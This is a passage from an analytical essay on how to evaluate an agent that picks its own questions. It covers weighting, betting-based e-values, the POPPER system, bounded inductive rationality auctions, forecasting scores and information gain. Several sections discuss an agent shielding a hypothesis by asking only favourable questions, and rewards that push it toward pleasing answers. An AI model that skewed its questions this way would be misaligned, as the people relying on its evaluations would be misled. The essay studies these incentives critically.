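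A reader who can't rule this out can estimate how much it would matter. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) constructs intervals that remain valid when selection depends on the answer itself, up to a stated limit. A simple version of this analysis can be applied to the agent that got four favourable corrosion answers out of ten. If a favourable answer made the agent at most twice as likely, and at least half as likely, to choose a corrosion question, the true corrosion share could be anywhere from 25 to 57 percent. The overall estimate of 65 percent then becomes a range from about 58 to 74 percent. This range doesn't account for chance in which questions came up.

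### Betting on whatever comes next

Both weighting and multicalibration need a population to generalise to, which a scientist often doesn't have. She runs an experiment, sees something interesting, and thinks of another that nobody had planned. *Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) proposes a way to measure evidence that allows for this.

Someone who doubts a hypothesis bets against it at odds that would be fair if it were true. Much like Sceptic in Vovk and Shafer's forecasting game, the gambler starts with $1 and never risks debt. If the dollar grows to $1,000, either the hypothesis is false or the gambler has been very lucky. Shafer gives the example of a weather forecaster who decides each day "on a whim" whether to forecast rain, temperature or something else. The whims don't matter because each day's bet is fair by the forecaster's own probabilities.

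The overconfident agent claims that each corrosion question has a 90 percent chance of a favourable answer, whatever the earlier answers were. A gambler who suspects that the true chance is 40 percent can bet on each question so that their money is multiplied by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, after a favourable answer and by 0.6/0.1 = 6 after an unfavourable one. If the agent is right, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × (0.4/0.9) + 0.1 × 6 = 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts with one dollar has about $1,820 after ten questions if four answers are favourable, and less than one cent if nine are.

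Suppose the gambler can choose each new question, and how to bet on it, after seeing all the earlier answers. If the hypothesis is true, every available bet still has an expected multiplier of 1, so the gambler's expected capital remains $1 whatever they choose. Now suppose they plan to stop as soon as they have $20. The chance of ever getting there can't exceed 1 in 20, because otherwise their expected capital would be more than $1. The same reasoning gives a general rule called Ville's inequality. If we reject a hypothesis only when the capital reaches 1/α, the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis is at most α, however the gambler chooses the questions and whenever they stop.

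Statisticians call a bet's payoff per dollar an *e-value*. *Safe Testing* (2019) proves that multiplying e-values controls the error rate even if the decision to continue depends on outside facts, such as whether there is money for another 50 patients. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), the design of a second experiment can also depend on the first one's results, and a different team can run it.

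The gambler must declare each bet before seeing the outcome and count the losing bets. Shafer imagines a scientist who tests 20 slightly different chemicals and finds an effect, significant at the 5 percent level, only with the last. In betting terms, she put $1 on each chemical, lost 19 times and won $20 once. She spent $20 to win $20, so she has no evidence. A reader who heard only about the last bet would think she had multiplied her money by 20. If the earlier results were promising but not significant, bets that didn't risk everything could have kept some of that evidence.

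Each question must also bear on the hypothesis. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, tested this with AI agents that choose their own experiments. Given a hypothesis such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", their system, POPPER, proposes a measurable effect that should exist if the hypothesis is true, tests for it in existing data, and converts the result into an e-value. It then uses the earlier results to choose the next test. While choosing, it has access only to descriptions of the datasets, so it cannot pick a test based on its outcome.

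For ZAP70, the first test found nothing and halved the starting capital to 0.5. The second raised it to 2.67, the third produced no usable result, and the fourth raised it to 30.78. This exceeded the system's threshold of 10, which corresponds to an error rate of at most 10 percent, so the system accepted the hypothesis.

To measure the error rate, Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that any accepted hypothesis was a mistake. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, POPPER accepted 8 to 10 percent of hypotheses on three sets of problems. When they removed the step in which a language model checks that each proposed test is relevant, the error rate rose to 34 percent on one set and 30 percent on another. An irrelevant test can succeed even when the main hypothesis is false. For instance, finding that ZAP70 is active in immune cells wouldn't show that it regulates interleukin-2. The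 check is also imperfect. It rated 85 percent of a sample of tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while human raters accepted 77 percent.

Betting doesn't ensure that the questions cover the subject. Like the traders in logical induction, a gambler can't profit from questions that nobody settles, so the overconfident agent's claim won't be rejected if nobody asks about corrosion. An agent can protect a hypothesis from rejection by asking only questions on which it does well. This won't raise the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, but it can reduce the chance of rejecting a false one to almost zero. Low capital is therefore poor evidence for a hypothesis unless the gambler chose questions that could have exposed its faults.

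High capital can also be hard to interpret. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) notes that multiplying e-values from several clinical trials works if all the trials test the same overall hypothesis. If that hypothesis is "the treatment has no effect in any of these trials", rejecting it means only that the treatment has an effect in at least one. Similarly, someone who gets rich by betting against all of an agent's credences together has shown that some are wrong, but might not know which.

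Betting can also produce an estimate if it is combined with weighting. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) bet separately against every possible value of a model's accuracy on a fixed list of questions. The values that the bets have not yet refuted form a range, which contains the true accuracy with the promised probability whenever the evaluator stops. The methods based on a fixed number of questions don't protect against stopping at a convenient moment.

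Every question again needs some chance of being drawn. A question with a tiny chance gets a huge weight when it is drawn, so the gambler has to bet small amounts to avoid going broke. If the least likely question has a hundredth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, the largest safe bet against an accuracy of 50 percent is about 67 times smaller than under uniform sampling. Partly for this reason, drawing questions uniformly sometimes did better than more sophisticated policies in Hsu and Shekhar's experiments.

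### What each method needs

| Method | Named target population? | Random choice? | What the agent must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | Yes | Yes | Each question's chance |
| Active inference | Yes | Yes | Each question's chance and the prediction for it, fixed before the answer |
| Multicalibration | Yes, but it can come later | No, if ignorability holds | Every feature that influenced the choice and is related to the answer |
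| Testing by betting | No | No | Every bet, including the losing ones, declared before the outcome |

An agent can easily record its chances of choosing each question as it goes along, but someone who has only its final report usually can't recover them, and may be left with after-the-fact checks such as the m-value. *Adaptive Inference for Functionals of M-Estimands* (2026) gives valid margins of error for data from a wide range of adaptive policies, but it assumes that the policy is known and leaves open when one could estimate it from the data instead.

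For an agent that invents its own questions, defining the target population is harder than keeping the records. Unlike a benchmark or a county's bridges, "everything one could ask about corrosion" doesn't come as a list. There are infinitely many sentences of arithmetic, so no rule can give them all the same positive chance of selection. The agent can still write a finite list and sample from it, but its preferences may then shape the list. Suppose it adds another 100 strength questions, again with 90 favourable answers. The true share for the longer list is 220 out of 300, or 73 percent, and a perfectly executed weighted sample will estimate that share. An agent with a stake in the conclusion should therefore leave the list to someone else, or at least publish it before asking anything, so that readers can object to its contents.

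## Does a duty to test promising proposals constrain what an agent investigates?

A duty to test promising proposals does constrain what an agent investigates in the long run. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* proposes a standard for choices under which an agent can keep rejecting an option that promises more than the agent expects to get only if it keeps trying the option and getting less than promised. If the options are questions, the agent can't ignore any of them forever. But it can put them off for any finite time, and a badly chosen reward can require it to ask biased questions.

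### Promises and records

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the idea behind logical induction from beliefs to choices. In each round, the agent picks one of a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume there is a fact about this.

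Along with each choice, the agent gives an *estimate* of the reward it is about to get. It can also draw on a collection of *hypotheses*. A hypothesis is a rule that produces, in each round, a recommended option and a *promise*, which is the reward it predicts for that option.

The agent meets the condition of *no overestimation* if its estimates are not too high on average in the long run. If eₜ is the estimate and rₜ the reward in round t, then for any positive margin, however small, the average

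[(e₁ − r₁) + … + (e_T − r_T)] / T

must eventually stay below that margin as T grows. Estimates may be too low.

A hypothesis *outpromises* the agent in a round if its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. To test a hypothesis, the agent has to take the option it recommends. A hypothesis's *test set* is the set of rounds that count as tests of it, and its *record* is the sum of reward minus promise over those rounds. If a hypothesis promised 0.7 in each of three tests and the rewards were 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, its record is −0.2 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.6.

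The agent *covers* a hypothesis if the hypothesis outpromises it only finitely many times, or if the record, evaluated at the rounds where the hypothesis outpromises the agent, falls without limit. So an agent can keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises more only if the total by which the hypothesis has fallen short of its promises keeps growing.

An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, for a class of hypotheses if it doesn't overestimate and it covers every hypothesis in the class. The class usually contains every hypothesis that a program can compute within some time limit.

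### A digit of π or a sure payment

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a repeated choice. In round t, one option pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The other pays a known amount x, which can change from round to round. If half of these digits are ones and the agent lacks the computing power to predict them better than chance, a sensible agent takes the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure payment when x is above 0.5.

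Suppose x alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. The table shows which policies survive as we add the conditions one at a time.

| Policy | Average reward | No overestimation | Plus covering "take x" | Plus covering "take the digit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only when x is 0.7 | 0.4 | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Always the digit | 0.5 | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Always x | 0.5 | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out |
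| Digit only when x is 0.3 | 0.6 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Oesterheld and colleagues remark that the no-overestimation condition by itself "does not constrain choice at all". For example, an agent could take the digit every time and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, because the estimates and the rewards both average 0.5. Calibration leaves the same gap in a different setting.

Suppose another hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. The payment always matches the promise, so the hypothesis's record is zero on any test set and can never fall without limit. The agent can therefore cover this hypothesis only if it outpromises the agent at most finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least x. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its rewards must then average at least 0.5. This rules out the policy in the top row but still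 allows the agent to take x every time.

The final hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent tests it in rounds chosen independently of the digits, each test gains 0.01 on average and the record rises without limit. So the agent can't keep rejecting this one either, and its estimate must eventually stay at 0.49 or above. The same argument applies to promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the long run the agent must estimate at least 0.5 when x is 0.3 and at least 0.7 when x is 0.7, which averages 0.6. It must also earn that much, which it can do only by following the policy in the bottom row in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

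The step with the digits requires the agent to decide which rounds count as tests before it sees the rewards. Otherwise, an agent could choose the digit often, count only the zeros, and give a well-calibrated hypothesis a terrible record. The definition of a test set alone doesn't forbid this, but Oesterheld and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the agent computes its tests from the information available at the time. This assumption amounts to Dawid's condition of admissible selection.

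### Why promises are needed

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent that tries each policy for a while and keeps the one that earns most can defend a bad policy by choosing when to test it. In their example, the agent picks from a set of numbers and receives the number it picks as its reward. One policy picks the highest number. A worse one picks the lowest number above 0.5, or the highest number if none is above 0.5.

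Suppose a bad policy would earn 0.2 and a good one 0.4 in half the rounds, and 0.6 and 0.9 in the other half. If the agent tests the good policy only in the poor rounds and the bad policy only in the rich ones, the good policy earns 0.4 on average and the bad one 0.6. The rewards are real, but the comparison favours the bad policy because the choice of tests is correlated with the results. Every deterministic rule for scheduling tests causes this kind of bias on some sequence of problems. Random testing would avoid it, as in a clinical trial, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want to assume that the agent can randomise independently of its environment.

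Promises that differ between poor and rich rounds avoid this problem without random draws. The good policy can come with a promise of 0.4 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones. These promises hold in whichever rounds the agent tests them, so it can't keep settling for 0.6 in the rich rounds.

This protection depends on how detailed the hypotheses' promises are. Suppose an option pays 0.9 in even rounds and 0.1 in odd rounds, and a hypothesis promises 0.5 every time. The promise is right on average, but an agent that tests it only in odd rounds will see the option fall short by 0.4 each time and may keep rejecting it. To force the agent to take the option in even rounds, the class must contain a hypothesis that promises 0.9 in even rounds and nothing in odd ones. Multicalibration is similarly limited, since it detects a bias only if one of its weightings picks out the cases where the bias occurs.

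### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one. It holds an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis has an account and bids its promise, or its whole balance if the promise is more than it can afford.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
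4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the digit of π loses 0.4 per win on average. If it starts with a balance of 2, it has little of it left after about four wins. After that, it can win a high-stakes auction only when it has saved enough allowance.

Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total allowance over time, but the average combined allowance per round must shrink towards zero. This restriction on the combined allowance limits overestimation. The estimate is the winning bid, so whenever the agent overestimates, some hypothesis loses that amount. No balance can go below zero, so the total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance.

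Giving hypotheses unlimited total allowances guarantees coverage. If a hypothesis outpromises the agent, its promise exceeds the winning bid, so its balance must be too small to cover that promise, and therefore below 1. If this keeps happening while its total allowance grows without limit, the hypothesis must have lost almost all of that money in tests, so its record falls without limit.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld describes the trade-off in setting the allowances. A larger allowance gets good hypotheses tested sooner, but it also pays for more tests of bad ones. The example in the paper gives the i-th hypothesis 1/(n × i²) in round n. Replacing n by its square root also meets both conditions, with very different results:

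| Allowance for hypothesis i in round n | When the tenth hypothesis can afford to bid 0.5 from its allowance alone | Upper limit on average overestimation over the first 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | About round 3 × 10²¹ | 0.012 |
| 1/(√n × i²) | About round 660 | 0.10 |

(A hypothesis can get there sooner if it wins some auctions with low bids and earns a profit.)

The auction takes very little computing. If each hypothesis needs on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the whole agent needs on the order of g(t) × q(t), where q must grow without limit but can do so extremely slowly. The agent keeps the total this low by considering only finitely many hypotheses at a time and adding new ones gradually. A logical inductor is much slower because it has to search for a whole set of prices, while the auction only finds the largest number on a list.

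The extra factor q can't be removed. If an agent ran within the same time limit as its hypotheses, one hypothesis could compute the agent's next choice, recommend a different option, and promise a reward of 1. That hypothesis would outpromise the agent whenever the agent's estimate was below 1, but the agent would never test it.

Testing also requires a BRIA to act on bad advice now and then, forever, although the share of rounds it spends on this can go to zero. Logical induction avoids this problem because, as Oesterheld explains to Filan, a market can test an unproven trader by giving it a tiny budget and tracking its bets, which hardly affects the prices. A BRIA has to follow advice to learn whether it is good, just as you can't find out whether advice to exercise more was good if you ignore it.

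### When the options are questions

Oesterheld and colleagues apply their criterion to bets and games and don't discuss inquiry. But their definitions allow the options to be questions and the reward to be whatever the agent gains by investigating the one it chooses, which seems to have several consequences.

Suppose a client pays the agent for each answer according to how useful it is. Answers about the strength of the new bridge design earn 0.3, answers about corrosion earn 0.5, and the supply of both is endless. The agent asks only about strength and estimates a reward of 0.3 each time. Its reward estimates are exactly right, and it can also be perfectly calibrated about the answers.

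Every day, the hypothesis "ask about corrosion, and earn 0.5" promises more than the agent's own estimate. The agent could keep rejecting it only if corrosion questions kept yielding less than promised, and they don't. So the agent must raise its estimate to 0.5, and because it may not overestimate, it must then earn 0.5 on average. It can do that only by asking about corrosion on all but a vanishing share of days, which calibration and non-exploitability do not require.

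The agent can't neglect corrosion questions completely, even if their answers are worth less than answers about strength. Take any corrosion question that stays available until someone asks it. One very simple hypothesis recommends that question every day, promising a reward of 1 until the agent asks it and nothing afterwards. If the agent never asked the question, this hypothesis would outpromise the agent on every day that the agent's estimate was below 1, and it would have no broken promises on its record, so the agent would be failing to cover it. An agent that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses must therefore eventually ask every question that stays available, unless its estimates are almost always 1 (in which case its rewards must also average 1).

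Under logical induction, the overconfident agent was safe from traders as long as nobody settled any corrosion questions. The duty to test removes this protection because a BRIA must eventually settle them.

The agent can delay these tests for a long time, though. If questions about strength earn more reward, it could ask one corrosion question on day 10, another on day 100, another on day 1,000, and continue at that rate. After a million days it would have asked six. Each would be a fair test of the hypothesis that recommended it, but six answers are weak evidence about corrosion, and the criterion doesn't require the agent to choose the questions at random. As with a logical inductor, what the agent does in its first million days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit.

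The set of available questions comes from outside the theory as well. If nobody puts corrosion on the menu, no hypothesis can recommend it.

### Rewards for pleasing answers

The reward also comes from outside, which can make the criterion harmful. Suppose the client pays 1 for each answer that favours the bridge and nothing for the others. As before, 90 percent of answers about strength and 40 percent of answers about corrosion favour the bridge.

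A hypothesis that recommends strength questions and promises a reward of 0.89 will deliver that reward on average, as will one that promises 0.899. By the argument about the digits of π, the agent's rewards must therefore average at least 0.9 in the long run, so it must ask about strength on all but a vanishing share of days. An agent that divided its time equally between the two subjects would average only 0.65 and violate the criterion. This standard, combined with this reward, therefore forbids a balanced question policy, which calibration permits.

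The criterion would have a similar effect on the police patrols in the model by Ensign and colleagues. If the reward is 1 for each day the officer discovers a crime, the criterion requires an agent choosing between areas with crime rates of 10 and 11 percent to send the officer to the 11 percent area almost every day, which was only an accidental result in the urn model.

The criterion can also be too weak to settle on a policy when several agents affect each other's rewards. Imagine two laboratories that choose each day between checking an old result and looking for a new one:

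| Choices | Reward to each laboratory |
|---|---|
| Both check | 0.6 each |
| Both look for something new | 0.3 each |
| One checks, the other looks for something new | 0.1 for the one that checks, 0.8 for the other |

A laboratory can guarantee itself at least 0.3 by looking for new results, whatever the other one does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in games like this, two BRIAs can end up arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. So the criterion allows both laboratories to check old results nearly every day, but also on only one day in a hundred, which would give them an average of 0.303.

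### Answers that pay off later

A BRIA tries to maximize only the current round's reward, but much of the value of an investigation tends to come later. Suppose the agent could spend a day checking its measuring instrument, which would earn nothing that day but raise the reward for corrosion answers from 0.3 to 0.6 for the next hundred days. A hypothesis that recommends the check and promises accurately must promise 0, so it never outpromises an agent that is earning 0.3. A hypothesis that promises more than 0.3 will be tested, but its record will worsen because the check earns nothing that day, and the later gains will go to whichever hypotheses win the auctions on the next hundred days.

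The person who sets the rewards could fix this by rewarding the check according to its later benefits. But they would then have to know how valuable the information is, which is a large part of the problem of choosing questions. Another solution, which Oesterheld mentions to Filan as the boring one, is to treat a longer period as a single round. If each round lasts 101 days and the options are plans for the whole round, all the theorems apply unchanged. But the agent then gets only one test every 101 days, and there are far more plans to test than there were questions.

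Oesterheld also sketches a version for an agent that discounts the future, so that a reward of 1 might count as 0.9 if it comes tomorrow and 0.81 the day after. Hypotheses would promise the discounted total of rewards from now on, and the winner of an auction would receive its payment gradually as the rewards came in. He thinks this probably works but hasn't analysed it in detail. One complication is that a hypothesis with a good long plan has to promise less from the start, because a bad hypothesis may outbid it halfway through and ruin the plan. A footnote in the paper suggests an alternative in which hypotheses bid on combinations of decisions.

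Some related auction systems handle delayed rewards by having bidders pay each other. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes one in which each round's winner pays its bid to the previous winner. A bidder might pay 0.2 for control today, check the instrument, and earn nothing that round. If another bidder then pays 0.6 for control because the instrument is now accurate, the first bidder makes a profit of 0.4. At equilibrium, each bidder has an incentive to offer what control is worth in the long run. *Economy of Minds* (2026) uses the same principle with AI agents that bid to take the next action, so that money flows back to those whose actions made later successes possible.

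*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, in a version where the winner pays only the second-highest bid, no bidder can gain by bidding differently when everyone bids the long-run value of their action. However, *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) points out that the full value is passed back only if the market contains an exact clone of every bidder. Without clones, if the best bidder thinks control is worth 0.6 and the next best thinks it is worth 0.35, whoever checked the instrument receives 0.35. With a clone, the second-highest bid is also 0.6, so they receive 0.6.

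These equilibrium results apply to bidders who already know what their actions are worth. They lack the part of the BRIA criterion that constrains inquiry, the requirement that the market test a bidder who promises more from a neglected question. No one seems to have proved that an agent can have this duty and also properly credit answers whose rewards come later.

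## Can the choice of questions itself be scored?

A score can rank policies for choosing questions only after someone has decided how much each answer matters. For an agent with a duty to test promising proposals, whoever sets its rewards makes that decision. If the agent were rewarded only for accurate credences, the usual accuracy scores would give it an incentive to ask easy or trivial questions.

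### What accuracy scores pay for

The *Brier score* is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so a lower score is better. Someone with a credence of p in a claim expects a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability p, and of p² with probability 1 − p:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The Brier score is *proper*, which means that on a fixed question, a forecaster expects to do best by stating her actual credence. But if she can choose the question, she has a reason to avoid claims she is unsure of, because she expects a penalty of about 0.01 on a claim she gives 99 percent and 0.24 on one she gives 60 percent.

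Ana's average penalty over her hundred days of rain forecasts is 0.15. If she had forecast only on the 50 days when she said 10 or 90 percent, it would have been 0.09, although she would have known no more about the weather. Adding up penalties instead of averaging them is worse, because anyone who never makes a forecast gets a perfect total of zero. If each answer instead earns 1 point minus its penalty, a thousand forecasts that the sun will rise earn nearly 1,000 points, while a hundred calibrated forecasts of 60 percent earn about 76.

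A forecaster can also choose how finely to divide a single question. Suppose she thinks tomorrow has a 50 percent chance of being dry, 30 percent of rain and 20 percent of snow. The table shows her expected total under three proper scores, signed so that higher is better.

| What she reports on | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, rain or snow | −0.62 | −1.03 | 2.29 |
| Dry or wet | −0.50 | −0.69 | 1.41 |
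| "Some kind of weather" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two scores reward her for saying nothing of substance, and the third rewards her for making more distinctions. Averaging the Brier score over the number of outcomes doesn't help, since "some kind of weather" still gets a perfect score of zero. Pérez Carballo (2023), in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, proves that a cleverer formula can't fix this. Under some standard conditions, no continuous score makes every coherent forecaster expect her own credences to do better than all other sets of credences, whatever propositions they cover.

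### How forecasting tournaments respond

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, uses two main scores. According to its *Scores FAQ*, the *Baseline score* compares a forecast with an even split between the possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gave probability q to the outcome that occurred gets 100 × (1 + log₂ q) points. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0, and one of 80 percent gains 68 points if it is right and loses 132 if it is wrong.

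The form of a question greatly affects the score. Suppose eight equally matched teams enter a competition, and a forecaster gives each a 12.5 percent chance of winning. On a single question with eight possible answers, the forecaster scores zero. If the organisers instead ask eight yes-or-no questions, the same forecasts earn 81 points for each of the seven losing teams and lose 200 on the winner. The forecaster gains about 365 points whoever wins, without knowing anything about the teams.

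The *Peer score* compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* explains why Metaculus chose it for tournaments. A forecaster who averages 40 Baseline points and 20 Peer points over 30 questions has totals of 1,200 and 600. If the organisers then add five questions like "Will the sun rise tomorrow?" and everyone answers 99.9 percent, the Baseline total rises to 1,700 but the Peer total stays at 600.

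Peer scores direct people towards questions on which they think the others are wrong. If a forecaster says 90 percent when everyone else says 60, then by her own credence she expects

100 × [0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4)] ≈ 23 points.

If she agrees with the crowd, she expects to gain nothing, however hard the question is. Scoring her this way makes sense if the aim is to improve the crowd's forecasts. But correcting the crowd about a football match earns as much as correcting an equally large error about a pandemic.

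To discourage people from picking only a few questions, Metaculus gives zero points for any question a forecaster skips and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each positive total. A forecaster who answers half the questions, and averages the same points on them as someone who answers them all, gets half the points and only about a quarter as much money. The organisers also give less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others. They often hide the crowd's forecast for part of the time a question is open, so that people can't copy it.

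Because Metaculus squares the totals, a forecaster in a small tournament can gain by gambling. A guaranteed total of 10 counts as 100, while an even chance of 0 or 20 counts as 200 on average. Metaculus describes the system as "essentially proper" only when there are enough independent questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that tournaments discourage people from sharing information, and that prizes for the top few places reward distorted probabilities. A forecaster could also open fake accounts and make bad forecasts with them, which Sempere and Lawsen give as a classic example of a reward that doesn't match the platform's goals. Metaculus has since changed its prizes, which cut the best forecaster's average share from 41 to 21 percent in Sylvain's recalculation of past tournaments. But any score that compares forecasters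 with each other gives them some reason to withhold information from each other.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* complained that Metaculus's older points system rewarded people for making large numbers of hasty predictions. Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied that more predictions made the site more useful. The newer Baseline Accuracy leaderboard still rewards people for making more predictions, and *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard* presents this as an attraction. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* argues that practically every scoring method distorts people's behaviour, is easy to game or is hard to interpret. Metaculus also doubts that a single perfect measure exists.

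In all these tournaments, someone else writes the questions and sets their weights. An agent that makes up its own questions has no organiser to do this.

### Comparing agents with different stocks of beliefs

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask which of two agents has the better set of beliefs. Talbot's *Repugnant Accuracy* compares an agent who is nearly certain of all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire with one who has only a vast number of faint hunches. Each hunch is a credence, slightly closer to the truth than 0.5, about whether there is a particle at some arbitrary place and time.

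Suppose a credence of c in a truth is worth 0.25 − (1 − c)². A credence of 0.5 is then worth nothing, certainty is worth 0.25, and a credence of 0.501 is worth about 0.001. Together, 251 credences of 0.501 in different truths are worth more than certainty in one truth, so enough of them would be worth more than all human knowledge. Talbot calls this the *epistemic repugnant conclusion*, after Parfit's argument that a huge population of people with barely decent lives could be better than a smaller, flourishing one.

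Talbot and Carr, in *Epistemic Expansions*, consider several rules for comparing such agents, and each has a serious fault:

| Rule | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Add up penalties for inaccuracy | Having no opinion counts as perfect, so the agent should drop every uncertain claim |
| Average the accuracy | Knowing one truth for certain is as good as omniscience |
| Add up points for distance from falsehood | Any new credence helps unless it is as wrong as possible |
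| Count only credences above 0.9 as good | Enough credences of 0.89 in truths do more harm than certainty in a falsehood |
| Make each credence count for less as the stock grows | Adding a fairly accurate credence can make the whole stock worse |
| Treat having no opinion as the most noncommittal credence | What is noncommittal depends on how we divide up the possibilities |
| Refuse to compare agents with opinions on different claims | Omniscience is no better than knowing one truth |

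Carr's example of the problem with averages is an agent who has a credence of 0.8 in one truth and then forms a credence of 0.6 in another. The agent's average Brier penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.10, even though the agent now leans the right way on two questions instead of one. The third rule seems to reward an agent for inventing concepts, such as a separate name for a friend on Tuesdays. The sixth rule is close to the Baseline score, and the example of the eight teams shows how much depends on how the possibilities are divided.

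Talbot's own solution is to weight claims by how interesting their topics are, so that accurate credences on boring topics, such as the number of dust motes on a desk, have no value or only an infinitesimal amount. A topic can be interesting without being useful, as with an elegant theorem that has no applications.

According to Talbot, Richard Pettigrew accepts the repugnant conclusion because he thinks the ways of avoiding it are just as implausible. Talbot replies that Pettigrew overlooked the distinction between interesting and boring topics. He adds that we could define a score for minutes spent watching paint dry and work out how to maximise it, but that wouldn't give anyone a reason to do so. Accuracy can justify norms of belief only if greater accuracy is recognisably better.

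Under this solution, however, the accuracy argument no longer shows that all credences should be coherent. Suppose an agent is 60 percent confident that a bridge's main cable is corroded, but only 50 percent confident that the cable is corroded or the bridge has an even number of rivets. This is incoherent, because the second claim is true whenever the first is. If both claims count equally, changing both credences to 55 percent reduces the total Brier penalty in every possible case. Now suppose the second claim is too boring to count. Changing the first credence makes the agent less accurate in some cases, and changing the second gains nothing, so no coherent alternative is better in every case. Giving the second claim any ordinary positive weight, however small, would restore the argument for coherence. But if boring claims in general had such a weight, enough hunches about particles would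 once again outweigh human wisdom.

### Information gain

Another approach is to score a question before anyone answers it, by how much uncertainty the answer should remove. Nelson and Movellan (2000), in *Active inference in concept induction*, trace the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley's work in 1956. It measures uncertainty about a set of hypotheses by their *entropy*, in bits:

H = −Σ P(h) × log₂ P(h).

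The *expected information gain* of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer.

In one of Nelson and Movellan's examples, the numbers 60, 80, 10 and 30 fit a hidden rule. Their model gives "multiples of 10" a probability of 94 percent and "multiples of 5" a probability of 6 percent, so the entropy is about a third of a bit. Asking whether 50 fits is useless, because the answer is yes under both rules. Asking about 15 shows which rule is correct and so gains the full third of a bit. Of 29 students who could test one number, 21 picked a multiple of 10 and only five picked an odd multiple of 5.

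For a yes-or-no claim that the answer settles completely, the gain in information about the claim itself depends only on the agent's credence:

| Credence | Expected Brier penalty | Expected Baseline points | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 53 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 92 | 0.08 |

In the last two columns, the expected Baseline score falls as the information gained rises, because the score is 100 minus 100 times the information gained. A calibrated forecaster who chooses questions to maximize her score will therefore choose the ones whose answers give her the least information.

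Information gain avoids the bias towards easy questions, but it treats all uncertainty alike. Learning whether a bridge has an odd number of rivets gains one bit, as does tossing a fair coin. Someone has to say which hypotheses matter to exclude such questions. The rivet question gains nothing if we only want to know whether the cable is corroded, but it is one of the best we could ask if we want to know the number of rivets.

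Expected information gain works well when a game's rules supply the hypotheses. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026), people and language models played a version of Battleship in which a player can either shoot at a hidden ship or ask a yes-or-no question about the board. The hypotheses are all the boards that fit what the player can see. For one model, Llama 4 Scout, 18.5 percent of questions gained no information. Having it propose several questions and pick the one with the highest expected gain virtually eliminated these. But information gain doesn't determine when to stop asking and shoot, so Grand and colleagues added a rule that compares the chance of a hit now with the chance after one more question. With these and other improvements, the model's win rate against people rose from 8 to 82 percent.

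An agent that has to think up its own hypotheses may do worse when it chooses questions by expected information gain. Chari and Pattanaik (2026), in *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, tested a learner that gets its candidate rules from a language model. When it chose numbers by expected information gain, it found the rule "multiples of 3 or 7" in 8 queries. It needed 13 when it chose numbers at random, and it hadn't found the rule after 50 when it tested only numbers that fitted its best guess. But with expected information gain it took 7 queries to find "multiples of 4", compared with 2 at random and 4 with numbers that fitted its best guess. In that run it asked about 64 and 32, became certain that the rule was "powers of 2", and took three more queries to discover its mistake. The experiment had only twelve rules, so small differences don't mean much. Still, expected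 information gain is calculated only over the hypotheses the learner is already considering, which may not include the right one.

The result also depends on whose credences we use. When Nelson and Movellan showed students the numbers 60, 51, 57 and 55, some of them tested another number in the same range. According to the model, the test was pointless because every such number was certain to fit. But an earlier group of students had given such numbers only a 72 percent chance of fitting on average, and for anyone with that credence the test was informative.

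### What an answer is worth to a decision

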